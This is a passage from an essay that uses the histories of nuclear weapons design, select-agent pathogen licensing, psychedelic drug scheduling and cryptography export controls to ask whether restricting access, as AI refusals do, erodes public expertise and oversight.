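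This result rules out the strongest form of the first premise, that only people trained by practising designers can design a nuclear weapon. It is weaker evidence of what an ordinary group could do. Frank suggested that not every group of three physicists would have succeeded, and placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and had two decades of published research that the wartime scientists lacked.

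The experiment produced a paper design, which is a set of instructions. A working device also needs people who can make the materials, build the parts and decide which of the inevitable flaws matter. Even experienced manufacturers have to keep making those decisions. In the late 1980s, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Livermore's designers were ruling on 150 to 200 reports of nicked or scratched parts a month for each weapon system. The experiment included none of this work, and its cost estimates were based on an assumed production complex with several hundred employees. Frank thought that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts, but that passing on real understanding was much harder.

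Dobson and Selden also depended on Livermore to tell them whether they had succeeded. They believed their design was credible but could not check it, and a country in their position would have had to build the weapon to find out. In computer security, by contrast, a researcher who writes an exploit can run it on a spare machine and see at once whether it works. Self-taught outsiders can therefore correct their own mistakes in a way the three physicists could not, and a refusal should do less lasting damage where learners have that kind of feedback.

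### What happened when the tests stopped

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had done fieldwork at Livermore, told Guernica in an interview that life at the laboratory had until then been organised around designing new weapons. Afterwards, some scientists were bitter that their main experiment was forbidden. One designer had told Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in 20 reached the test schedule, and that men had wept at their colleagues' reactions to their ideas. Young designers learned what their seniors would trust by competing for tests, so when testing ended they lost part of their training as well as their data.

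The United States had observed an earlier voluntary moratorium on testing for three years from 1958. Veterans told MacKenzie and Spinardi that as experienced colleagues left, those who remained came to trust their computer programs more. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile. If the veterans remembered correctly, the laboratories had become more confident while their knowledge was getting less reliable. This is worse than ignorance that people recognise, because nobody inside has a reason to ask for help.

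In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss the laboratory's future. Several feared that people without experience of testing would be too willing to approve new or modified weapons, especially if they had designed the weapons themselves or wanted to please Washington. One participant suggested that without tests the United States should consider giving up its ability to design weapons, and the published discussion records no objection.

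The government chose to pay to keep the ability. Under a programme called stockpile stewardship, the laboratories use simulations, smaller experiments and inspections to assess ageing weapons without exploding them. In 2013 Dennis still estimated that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer, and described the experts' tacit knowledge as vital to the programme. The funding kept the profession going after full tests ended, but it is harder to say whether it preserved the same skill. A designer who has only compared simulations with smaller experiments has never had a full test prove them wrong, and only a return to testing could show how much that matters.

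Manufacturing skill proved less durable. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, recount how the United States tried in the early 2000s to resume production of a material used in Trident missile warheads. The work ran into difficulties and rising costs because specialists had retired since the Cold War and priorities had shifted. One of the best-funded technical institutions in the world had accidentally lost skill it needed. Institutions evidently retain the skills they keep paying people to use, but they can lose others without noticing.

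### Skill that belonged to teams and places

Biological weapons programmes lost skill even while they were running. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that their success depended on how they organised and managed their work, and that secrecy hindered them by restricting the spread of knowledge. Her 2014 book of the same title compares the American and Soviet programmes with smaller ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She interviewed former participants in the two large programmes.

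According to a review by Eden and colleagues, one of the main findings of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book is that skills were hard to transfer. The American and Soviet programmes suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams, and Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also cites a legitimate influenza study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out. Much of what the team learned could not fit into the resulting eight-page journal article.

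Secrecy also harmed insiders. Covert programmes kept colleagues apart and chose some staff for loyalty over competence, and Soviet scientists sometimes falsified results. This complicates step 5 of the chain, in which approved institutions keep the help that outsiders lose, because an institution with better tools than anyone outside can still do poor work if its members cannot discuss that work freely.

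Kathleen Vogel, who has collaborated with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, similarly criticises assessments of biological threats that consider technical factors and ignore the social setting. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* examines a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan and finds that the necessary skill lay in its staff's accumulated experience, which money, equipment and written recipes could not replace.

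Reviewers found gaps in the argument of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. The political scientist Jacques Hymans objected that she never says what would count as a successful programme. He also wondered how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was as badly organised as she describes. His colleague Alexander Montgomery noted that she does not clearly separate creating knowledge from preserving it. An organisation may be good at solving new problems but poor at teaching its solutions to the next generation. Whether public expertise shrinks is mainly a question of preservation, so her cases bear on it less directly than the history of nuclear testing does.

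Machines can also take over work that once required tacit skill. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a standard method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but later any laboratory could buy a machine and train people to use it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new equipment still needs skilled users. Both can be right about different tasks, and history alone is not enough to predict which tasks an AI assistant will make routine for a beginner.

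### Who could check the experts?

When the laboratories warned that nuclear weapons would become unreliable without tests, few outsiders could tell whether they were right. In May 1993 the Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had to assess a proposal for 15 more tests. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, she invited the laboratory directors to make their case and then, to their dismay, invited three leading physicists who supported a test ban to argue with them in front of her.

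At least one of the three, Ray Kidder, came from Livermore. So did Hugh DeWitt, who had argued in Physics Today that a test ban was technically feasible and that the laboratories should stop opposing it. The magazine introduced him as "a critic on the inside". Both men disagreed publicly with their employer's position, but they could practise their speciality only with the state's permission, so neither was an independent expert. Spaulding, a more recent critic, works outside government but learned the subject through its programme. In *Putting Science to Work for Security*, Spaulding describes training professionally in the science of stockpile stewardship and later testifying against renewed tests on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

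These few examples suggest that a field can keep some oversight after its expertise becomes concentrated, as long as insiders are free to dissent and some of them leave. Such oversight is fragile, because the institution under scrutiny decides whom to train and can punish dissent. The examples don't show that every competent critic came from the weapons laboratories.

Amateurs could contribute more to public debate about how nuclear weapons work than about whether they are reliable. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing a writer's inferences about how the hydrogen bomb works. It failed, and the case drew attention to the article and seemed to confirm parts of it. But readers who understood the principle still could not judge whether an ageing warhead would work. The claims that mattered for policy rested on experience that outsiders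 did not have.

Philip Egert, one of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, says the United States has a dismal record of assessing foreign biological weapons programmes because its analysts counted materials and equipment but neglected the skill needed to use them. Underestimating the skill required can also encourage adversaries. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. More people with practical experience might have corrected that impression if they had been free to speak.

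### Fields that never had a public

The main weakness of the analogy is that neither field had a large public community of independent experts to lose, so there is no baseline from which to measure a decline. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it. Even Dobson and Selden, who read only public sources, needed security clearances, because their own work became classified as they produced it. Biological weapons programmes were also secret, and after the 1972 treaty banning such weapons they were illegal.

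The histories are therefore most useful for steps 4 and 5, which concern how skill decays when unused and survives in institutions that pay for it. They give almost no information about steps 2 and 3, because they cannot show whether independent experts who meet an obstacle give up or find help elsewhere.

A nuclear test ban took away hands-on practice, as the move away from vaginal breech births did, so it should have damaged skill more than AI refusals do. But unlike vetted access to AI, the ban gave the most trusted insiders no advantage, because it applied to everyone.

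The two cases also differ in whether losing expertise is desirable. For supporters of disarmament, losing weapons skills is part of the purpose. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the processes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. In computer security or virology, the same loss would slow defenders as well as attackers. A closer comparison would be a field in which many people already worked openly when restrictions arrived.

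## Research placed behind licences: dangerous pathogens and psychedelic drugs

American microbiologists could keep anthrax and plague bacteria without a licence until the early 2000s, and psychiatrists studied LSD with few restrictions until the 1960s. Researchers in both fields were already publishing openly when the restrictions arrived, so the periods before and after can be compared. Licensing also gives approved people an advantage over everyone else, as vetted access to AI does.

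### What the American rules required

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial collection. No law stopped a private person from owning them. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports that Harris eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud because he had used a false letterhead to place the order. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that created a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could do the most harm as weapons. From 1997, laboratories had to register if they sent or received a listed agent, but not if they kept one they already had. When someone posted anthrax spores to American addresses in 2001, killing five people, the FBI asked which laboratories held the bacterium, but the government probably had only an incomplete list.

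Congress then passed two stricter laws. The first, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification. It also barred "restricted persons" from handling select agents. Restricted persons include people with convictions or pending charges for serious crimes, users of illegal drugs, anyone who has been committed to a mental institution, and most visitors from countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism.

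The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the registration requirement to every laboratory that possessed a listed agent. A registered laboratory had to limit access to staff with a legitimate need, submit their names and fingerprints for a security check, and admit inspectors. Casadevall and Relman (2010) report that an unregistered laboratory that finds a listed organism in a patient's sample must destroy it or send it to a registered one. The government exempted some weakened strains, which anyone could continue to study.

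In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory, told Grant how the rules had affected newcomers. She got clearance for a maximum-security laboratory in about a month in 1998, but by 2010 a new colleague waited six to nine months just to begin training at the level below. Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012) reported in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* that the background investigation alone takes 3 to 24 months, depending on the clearance. The trainee then works beside an experienced mentor until a committee approves independent access. The system is slow, but it ensures that trainees learn tacit skills from experienced people.

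Thousands of people accepted these conditions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported in 2008 that 9,918 people had approval through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the human side of the programme, and 4,336 through its agricultural counterpart. Morse counts more than 13,000 people at over 400 sites at the end of 2012. All of them needed permission to do this work, so almost by definition the laws ended independent work on the listed live pathogens. Whether the licensed community then shrank, or came to depend on a few institutions, is a separate question.

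### More papers, and far more money per paper

The main attempt to find out is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, which Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2010. They used bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, to examine papers on anthrax and Ebola virus from before and after the laws, excluding reviews and other work that the rules did not affect. They counted papers and authors, tracked when new authors entered the field and how long they stayed, and used joint authorship to map which institutions worked together. Their comparison was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. They also interviewed researchers by telephone.

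To estimate efficiency, they divided the number of papers by the research funding recorded in two federal databases. The first two columns of figures below are their results. The third shows what would have happened if the efficiency of research on all three organisms had fallen by 35 per cent, as it did for *Klebsiella*.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Expected after 2002 at the *Klebsiella* rate | Unexplained shortfall |
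|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 17 | None |

The comparison leaves about 58 per cent of the fall in papers per million dollars unexplained for anthrax and 39 per cent for Ebola. Dias and colleagues reported a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of select agent research, but those multiples include the general decline that also affected *Klebsiella*. After allowing for that decline, an anthrax paper cost about 3.7 times as much as expected and an Ebola paper about 1.5 times as much. The anthrax estimate is sensitive to rounding. If the true figure were 2.5 or 3.5 papers per million dollars, the multiple would be 4.4 or 3.2.

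Most of the other results contradict the idea that licensing shrinks and concentrates a field. After 2002, the numbers of papers, authors and participating institutions all rose, and the institutions collaborated more. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) quotes the team as writing that research "did not become centralized around a few gatekeeper institutions", although they had expected it to. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) adds that there was no mass exodus of American scientists and the Army collaborated much more than before.

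There were two exceptions. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined in some anthrax research, though not in research on Ebola. Many new scientists also entered the field but soon left, a pattern that Dias and colleagues did not find in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed subject after finishing their degrees. A count of authors can therefore overstate how much skill a field has. If each newcomer needs months of clearance and a personal mentor but leaves after one or two papers, experienced staff spend much of their time training people who will not replace them.

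The finding about gatekeepers is also limited because it only compares licensed institutions with one another. It shows that work spread among more of them, but a self-employed microbiologist who gave up a culture in 2003 would appear in the data only as an author who stopped publishing, if at all.

### Did the rules raise the cost?

Morse, who worked at the CDC, accepted that anthrax and Ebola papers had become more expensive but doubted that the regulations were the only reason. Dias and colleagues had not considered what kind of research the money paid for. Animal studies in high-security laboratories cost far more than work with cells in a dish, and the price of laboratory animals had risen. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to research grants. Morse had co-chaired the government committee that drafted the framework for the original rules, so he had some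 stake in defending them.

His point about salaries is the weakest, because *Klebsiella* researchers presumably faced the same change, so the comparison already allows for it. His point about animal studies is stronger. Shurtleff and colleagues explain that developers of drugs and vaccines against such pathogens usually cannot test whether their products work by exposing people to the disease, so American regulators accept evidence from animals instead. These studies need more staff and documentation, and they compete with basic research for laboratory space. If much of the new money went into developing vaccines, it would have produced fewer papers per dollar even without security rules.

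Comparing the years before and after the 2002 law also cannot separate the law's effect from that of increased funding, because the anthrax letters led to both the law and a surge in biodefence spending. If funding for a topic increases tenfold and the number of papers triples, papers per million dollars fall by 70 per cent even though nobody has been prevented from working. A better comparison would have been an unregulated pathogen whose funding rose just as quickly. Dias and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not match grants to particular papers.

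Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told Grant that all the researchers she interviewed complained about paperwork, and that some said their work took twice as long. Money that would have paid for research went on cameras, guards and walls. Staff had to record the exact volume of a sample even when they moved it between containers in the same laboratory. These accounts make it likely that regulation explains some of the shortfall, but they don't establish how much.

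Casadevall and Relman looked for the same effect within anthrax research. The bacterium causes disease mainly through its toxins and a protective capsule. The rules exempt a widely used weakened strain that makes the toxins but has no capsule. Strains with a capsule remained on the list. A search of the PubMed database found 1,049 papers on anthrax toxin and 171 on the capsule. Casadevall and Relman call this a tenfold difference, though the ratio is about six to one. They argue that because the toxins and the capsule are both essential to the disease, scientists most likely chose the topic they could study without registering.

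That is plausible, but their search did not separate papers from before and after the rules. Casadevall and Relman also mention that anthrax toxins have possible uses in treating cancer, which could have attracted researchers anyway. The figures would be much stronger evidence if they showed that the gap widened after 2002.

### What researchers reported, and what they destroyed

In surveys that Morse summarises, researchers more often reported irritation with the rules than leaving the field. In 2004 and 2005, over 20 per cent of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40 per cent had spent research funds on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4 per cent agreed that the government should regulate these agents, though many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. They had reason to worry, since Popular Science's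 *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described a graduate student who faced prison and heavy fines for keeping anthrax samples.

Surveys of people who work with select agents leave out those who quit the work. According to Morse, more than one prominent scientist publicly abandoned it rather than meet the new requirements. Casadevall and Relman point out that there is no good measure of research that never took place. Studies of AI refusals have the same gap, since a person who stops asking leaves no record of a refused request.

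Some researchers destroyed their cultures. Anne Vidaver, a plant pathologist in Nebraska, was studying a bacterium that makes grass poisonous to sheep when the government added it to the list. She could not get the money for the new security measures, so she destroyed her stock. A government laboratory held duplicates of hers, but she told KUNC (*Curbs on pathogens pose dilemma for scientists*, 2011) that colleagues had destroyed unique samples. Casadevall and the microbiologist Michael Imperiale surveyed microbiologists across the country and documented 13 cases in which cultures were destroyed. Imperiale said they could not tell how many others there had been.

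The dispute is partly about whether laboratories had practical alternatives to destroying their microbes. The CDC said it helped laboratories transfer unwanted microbes and often paid for shipping. Casadevall replied that a hospital has only a few days to act, and that busy staff find destruction easier than the paperwork. Morse questioned how many collections had already been lost for lack of funding, and *Preserving US microbe collections sparks future discoveries* likewise lists loss of funding and the death or retirement of staff among the usual causes. The 13 episodes show that regulation led to the destruction of some material, but the scale is unknown. Losing a culture also differs from losing a skill, because practice cannot recreate a unique strain.

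### Anthrax research at the Institut Pasteur

France adopted even stricter controls, under the heading of *micro-organismes et toxines*. Goossens (2024), who worked on anthrax at the Institut Pasteur for many years, describes them in *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*. He calls his essay personal and sometimes subjective, and he had a stake in the rules because they governed his own work.

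One French rule controls any sample that might contain a stretch of anthrax DNA longer than 500 base pairs, the units of DNA length. Laboratories must declare these samples, track them and store them in a restricted area. The anthrax genome has more than five million base pairs, so the rule covers tiny fragments that could not infect anyone. At first, officials could even treat common molecules as controlled if a laboratory had purified them from anthrax bacteria, but they later corrected this. By 2023 the penalties had reached five to seven years in prison and fines of €375,000 to €750,000.

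Goossens writes that many laboratories did not want to enter this system and that part of France's stock of biological material was destroyed, though he gives no figures. Scientists felt that the state suspected them in particular and doubted that the rules would deter an attacker, because anthrax occurs naturally in France. Goossens also thought a human vaccine containing anthrax material would be easier to develop elsewhere in Europe.

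In 2015 the Institut Pasteur ended its anthrax research. Goossens does not say that the regulations caused the decision, and he mentions other pressures, such as scarce money and projects that last only two or three years. He expects that, as a result of the decision, future researchers will have to rediscover the unwritten hints that laboratories had passed around on how to grow the bacterium and activate its spores. Collins found the same kind of knowledge missing from published accounts of lasers.

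The institute had stopped its anthrax research once before. It gave up producing animal vaccines in the early 1970s, when there were no such controls, and did little work on the bacterium until a new group began in 1986. That group made important discoveries using genetic methods that had not existed earlier. A field can therefore close without a licensing law, and a gap of more than a decade need not ruin it, at least if other laboratories continue.

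### Psychedelic drugs under the strictest schedule

*Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) compares the select agent list with American drug schedules, which rank drugs by medical value and potential for abuse. Moving an entry to a less restrictive category is hard in both systems. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs that the government considers prone to abuse and without an accepted medical use. Scientists may study them only with a special registration, secure storage and approval for each human trial.

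A drug can leave Schedule I if researchers show that it has a medical use, but being on the schedule makes the necessary trials slower and more expensive. Casadevall and Relman describe a similar problem with pathogens. The lack of a vaccine is one reason for listing an organism, and the resulting rules slow down work on the vaccine. Regulators sometimes make an exception, as when they removed the fungus that causes soybean rust from the list, partly because farmers urgently needed research on it.

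Psychedelic research was substantial before the restrictions. Sandoz, the Swiss company that discovered LSD, supplied it to psychiatrists from the late 1940s. In *Psychedelic Drugs Reconsidered* (1979), Lester Grinspoon and James Bakalar estimated that researchers published more than 1,000 clinical papers, covering about 40,000 patients, between 1950 and the mid-1960s.

Scheduling was only one of several causes of the decline, which began before Congress created the schedules in 1970. A 1962 law required companies to prove with controlled trials that their drugs worked, and Sandoz stopped supplying American researchers in 1966 as recreational use spread. The historian Matthew Oram argues in *Efficacy and Enlightenment* (2014) that the difficulty of proving that LSD worked contributed as much to the decline as public controversy did. Controlled trials usually hide from patients whether they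 have received the drug or a placebo, but people generally notice when they have taken LSD.

Some authorised work continued. A group at Spring Grove, near Baltimore, gave psychedelics to patients until the late 1970s. For more than a decade after that, the United States had almost no human trials. Research on animals continued, including work by the pharmacologist David Nichols at Purdue University on how psychedelics affect the brain.

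Nichols, David Nutt and Leslie King argued in *Effects of Schedule I Drug Laws on Neuroscience Research and Treatment Innovation* (2013) that drug controls had made research on psychedelics difficult and in many cases almost impossible. Nutt and Nichols both worked in the field and wanted the rules relaxed. Nutt later told the *Guardian* that in a British trial of psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, the first patient received the drug 32 months after the team won its grant. He said each dose cost £1,500, when he thought £30 would have been reasonable.

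Ketamine, which also alters perception, offers a rough comparison with psilocybin. It was never in Schedule I, and doctors already used it as an anaesthetic. In 2000, researchers reported that it relieved depression, and in 2019 American regulators approved a form of it for that purpose. Psilocybin research moved more slowly. But ketamine had advantages besides its legal status, since hospitals already had supplies of it and decades of safety records.

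### What continued underground

People went on using psychedelics illegally and teaching others how to use them. Leo Zeff, a Californian psychologist, continued to treat clients secretly. According to Michael Pollan's history *How to Change Your Mind* (2018), he worked with about 3,000 people and trained about 150 other guides. Hobbyists learned to grow psilocybin mushrooms at home from a manual published in 1976. The chemist Alexander Shulgin had a federal licence to handle scheduled drugs and invented many new ones in a laboratory behind his house. He published the recipes in 1991 and gave up the licence after federal agents raided the laboratory in 1994.

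Underground practitioners preserved practical skills, such as how to prepare a person for the experience and calm someone who panics. But they did not produce the evidence that doctors and regulators needed. They could not run controlled trials or scan people's brains, and because they risked arrest, they had little reason to report injuries. The estimates of Zeff's work are also impossible to check.

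Authorised human research resumed in 1990, when the psychiatrist Rick Strassman began giving the psychedelic DMT to volunteers in New Mexico. In 2006 Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published an influential study of psilocybin in 36 healthy people. William Richards, a co-author, had worked at Spring Grove in the 1970s. Private donors funded much of the revival. In 2021 the National Institutes of Health awarded what Johns Hopkins described as the first federal grant in over 50 years for a treatment study of a classic psychedelic.

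All of this happened while the drugs remained in Schedule I. Regulators had become more willing to approve studies, and researchers had found new sources of money. The gap in human trials had also been shorter than a career, so some of the earlier practitioners could still teach. This case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

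### Funding and the route around the licence

Two differences between these cases best explain their results: whether funding for licensed research rose or fell, and whether people could do related work without a licence.

| Case | Funding | Work possible without a licence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American anthrax research after 2002 | Rose sharply | Legal research on exempt strains | More papers and institutions, but higher costs and turnover |
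| American Ebola research after 2002 | Rose | Very little with live virus | More papers and institutions, with a smaller rise in cost |
| Anthrax research at the Institut Pasteur | Institute ended its support in 2015 | Legal research on related bacteria | Research stopped and skill was at risk |
| American psychedelic research from the late 1970s to 1990 | Very little for human trials | Illegal but inexpensive use | Trials stopped while secret practice continued |
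| American psychedelic research after 1990 | Donors, later joined by government | Illegal but inexpensive use | Trials resumed under the same schedule |

The size of the licensed research community tracks funding most closely. Anthrax research grew in the United States despite the new rules, and psychedelic research recovered although the drugs' legal schedule had not changed. But the same fears affected both funding and regulation. Fear of terrorism brought both rules and money to pathogen research, while alarm about drug use brought rules to psychedelic research and made funders wary of it. The five cases therefore cannot show what effect funding or regulation would have had alone.

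The kind of knowledge that survived depended more on what people could do without a licence. Scientists who worked on exempt anthrax strains could publish their methods and train students openly. Underground therapists could teach only people they trusted, and most of what they learned stayed out of the scientific literature. Ebola researchers had almost no unlicensed option. Until 2013, the government did not exempt even a version of the virus that cannot reproduce normally.

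AI refusals don't change whether biology research is legal, so a refused researcher can still use other sources and publish the results. Refusals should therefore be less damaging than a licensing law. But they don't come with the grants that drew newcomers into anthrax research, so an amateur who finds the work harder doesn't have funding as a reason to persist.

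## Cryptography and security research under legal restriction

Cryptography gained a public research community in the 1970s, while the American government was trying to keep the subject secret. Its history is a closer parallel to AI refusals than the history of weapons, pathogens or psychedelic drugs, because cryptographers needed a computer but no restricted material.

### How a public science formed

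In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a line that others could overhear. Until then the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had a near monopoly on advanced cryptography in the United States. According to a declassified NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency regarded the technique as classified, even though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked it out without secret material.

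In July 1977, Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its next symposium might break arms export law. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that Meyer gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

The legal threat did not stop the research, but it weighed most on newcomers. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend Hellman, but warned that Hellman would have to serve any jail sentence himself. The lawyer advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own work, partly because a long court case would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor. They stood on stage while Hellman spoke for them, and the government took no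 action.

Secrecy orders, which forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions, had a firmer legal basis. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for an encryption device and faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disobeyed. Another order covered an inexpensive voice scrambler that three engineers in Seattle planned to sell. The government lifted both orders within months, after widely reported protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, had requested the scrambler order despite disagreement among his staff. According to an official history quoted in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), two of the agency's directorates opposed it, and one official argued that too much of the technology was already public.

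Inman also wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research, but found no support in Congress or the White House. He settled for a voluntary scheme, which a study group recommended in 1981. Researchers could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes but not insist on them. By 1982 it had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Wallerstein estimated that the whole field had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, which means that many of them must have taken part. Davida was the only member of the study group to vote against the scheme. He feared that it would become compulsory, but it never did.

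The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research. It described the review scheme as still in effect, but Inman recalled that the scheme fell apart after about a decade because cryptography had gained so many uses.

In Henrich's model, a few dozen people are too few to sustain a hard-to-copy skill. But the central methods of cryptography were mathematical, and print conveys mathematics far more completely than it conveys a laboratory technique. After *Scientific American* described the RSA cipher in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to the cipher's inventors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to request the technical report.

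The NSA had more success with funding and technical standards. It already reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of basic research. In its internal history, the NSA regrets that reviewers approved the grant behind RSA because the proposal was too vague for them to see the threat. In 1980 the agency offered to fund Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, in place of the foundation. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified, and the foundation funded it after all. Otherwise, he would have had to choose between the NSA's money and the freedom to publish.

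### What export controls held back

American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. They could usually avoid the strictest rules by limiting keys to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and 40 bits allow about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

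Critics said the controls were pointless because encryption was available everywhere. By March 1996 Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. The National Research Council replied that encryption could be available without being widely used. Few foreign companies built it into ordinary software, where most people would use it, so the controls had slowed its spread. The council concluded that the controls can hold back products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge".

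A long list of foreign products also did not prove that foreign skill was high. The council looked at the brochures and manuals of several and found basic mistakes, such as a British product that accepted a single-character key. It had no reason to think comparable American products were better.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that the development of encryption products abroad was growing and spreading to more countries. It listed 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). The 2016 survey repeated the exercise and found 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. Both surveys count products, so they cannot show whether cryptographers moved abroad or American expertise declined.

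The National Research Council reported some direct signs that American export rules influenced where companies did encryption work. The American company RSA Data Security announced it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software. A large American bank complained that one American working on its software in England could bring the product under the rules, which gave the bank a reason to hire a non-American instead.

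The controls also affected American customers, who could legally buy encryption of any strength. Companies preferred to sell one version everywhere, so Americans often got the weak one. Small companies without lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out. Large firms therefore gained an advantage, even while the academic field thrived. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes new rules that, in January 2000, replaced most of this system with a review before sale and reports afterwards.

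### Three official designs that outsiders checked

In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher designed by IBM, for use by government and business. Diffie and Hellman argued that its 56-bit key was too short. In 1977 they published an estimate that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try every key in about 20 hours. They put its cost at $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford. Officials thought such a machine was impractical and adopted the cipher with its key length unchanged. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

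The Clipper chip, which the White House announced in 1993, was meant to encrypt telephone calls while leaving the police a way to listen. Each chip sent a packet containing the key for the call, encrypted so that only the government could read it. The receiving chip would not work unless the packet passed a check, so users could not simply remove the packet.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a card that used the same system. His *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) showed that the check was only 16 bits long, so a random packet had a one in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could keep generating packets until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The call would go through, but the police would find no usable key in the packet. *The New York Times* put the discovery on its front page. The NSA did not dispute it, but said people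 who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose simpler methods. Clipper soon failed, though probably more because few people wanted it than because of the flaw. The government had adopted the standard in February 1994 even though almost every written comment opposed it.

Dual_EC was a method of generating random numbers, which encryption needs to make keys that nobody can guess. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, approved it in 2006 with the NSA's backing. It relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and the standard did not explain how the points were chosen. In a short conference talk in 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever picked the points could have kept a secret number that linked them. With that number and about 32 bytes of output, an eavesdropper could predict all of the generator's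 later output. Shumow and Ferguson demonstrated this with two points they had chosen themselves.

Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of keeping the number for the official points, and had no way to find out whether anyone had. Outsiders could find the fault with mathematics alone, but they could not make the authorities act on it. NIST left Dual_EC in the standard, and RSA Data Security's successor kept it as the default in a widely used toolkit. NIST did not advise against using it until September 2013, six years after the public warning, when newspapers had reported on NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked.

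### Would insiders have disclosed the same faults?

Insiders had helped to create the weakness in DES. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. With the shorter key, an agency with enough computing power could still break the cipher. In 1979 Inman publicly called the claim that the NSA had weakened DES "totally false".

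The NSA's changes to the cipher's tables appear to have strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that few people then knew about. Many outsiders also wrongly suspected that the agency had hidden a trapdoor in the tables. IBM's designers knew of the attack by 1974 and kept quiet at the agency's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two academics in Israel, rediscovered it and published it around 1990. Secrecy had kept the public from learning about a strength of DES as well as a weakness.

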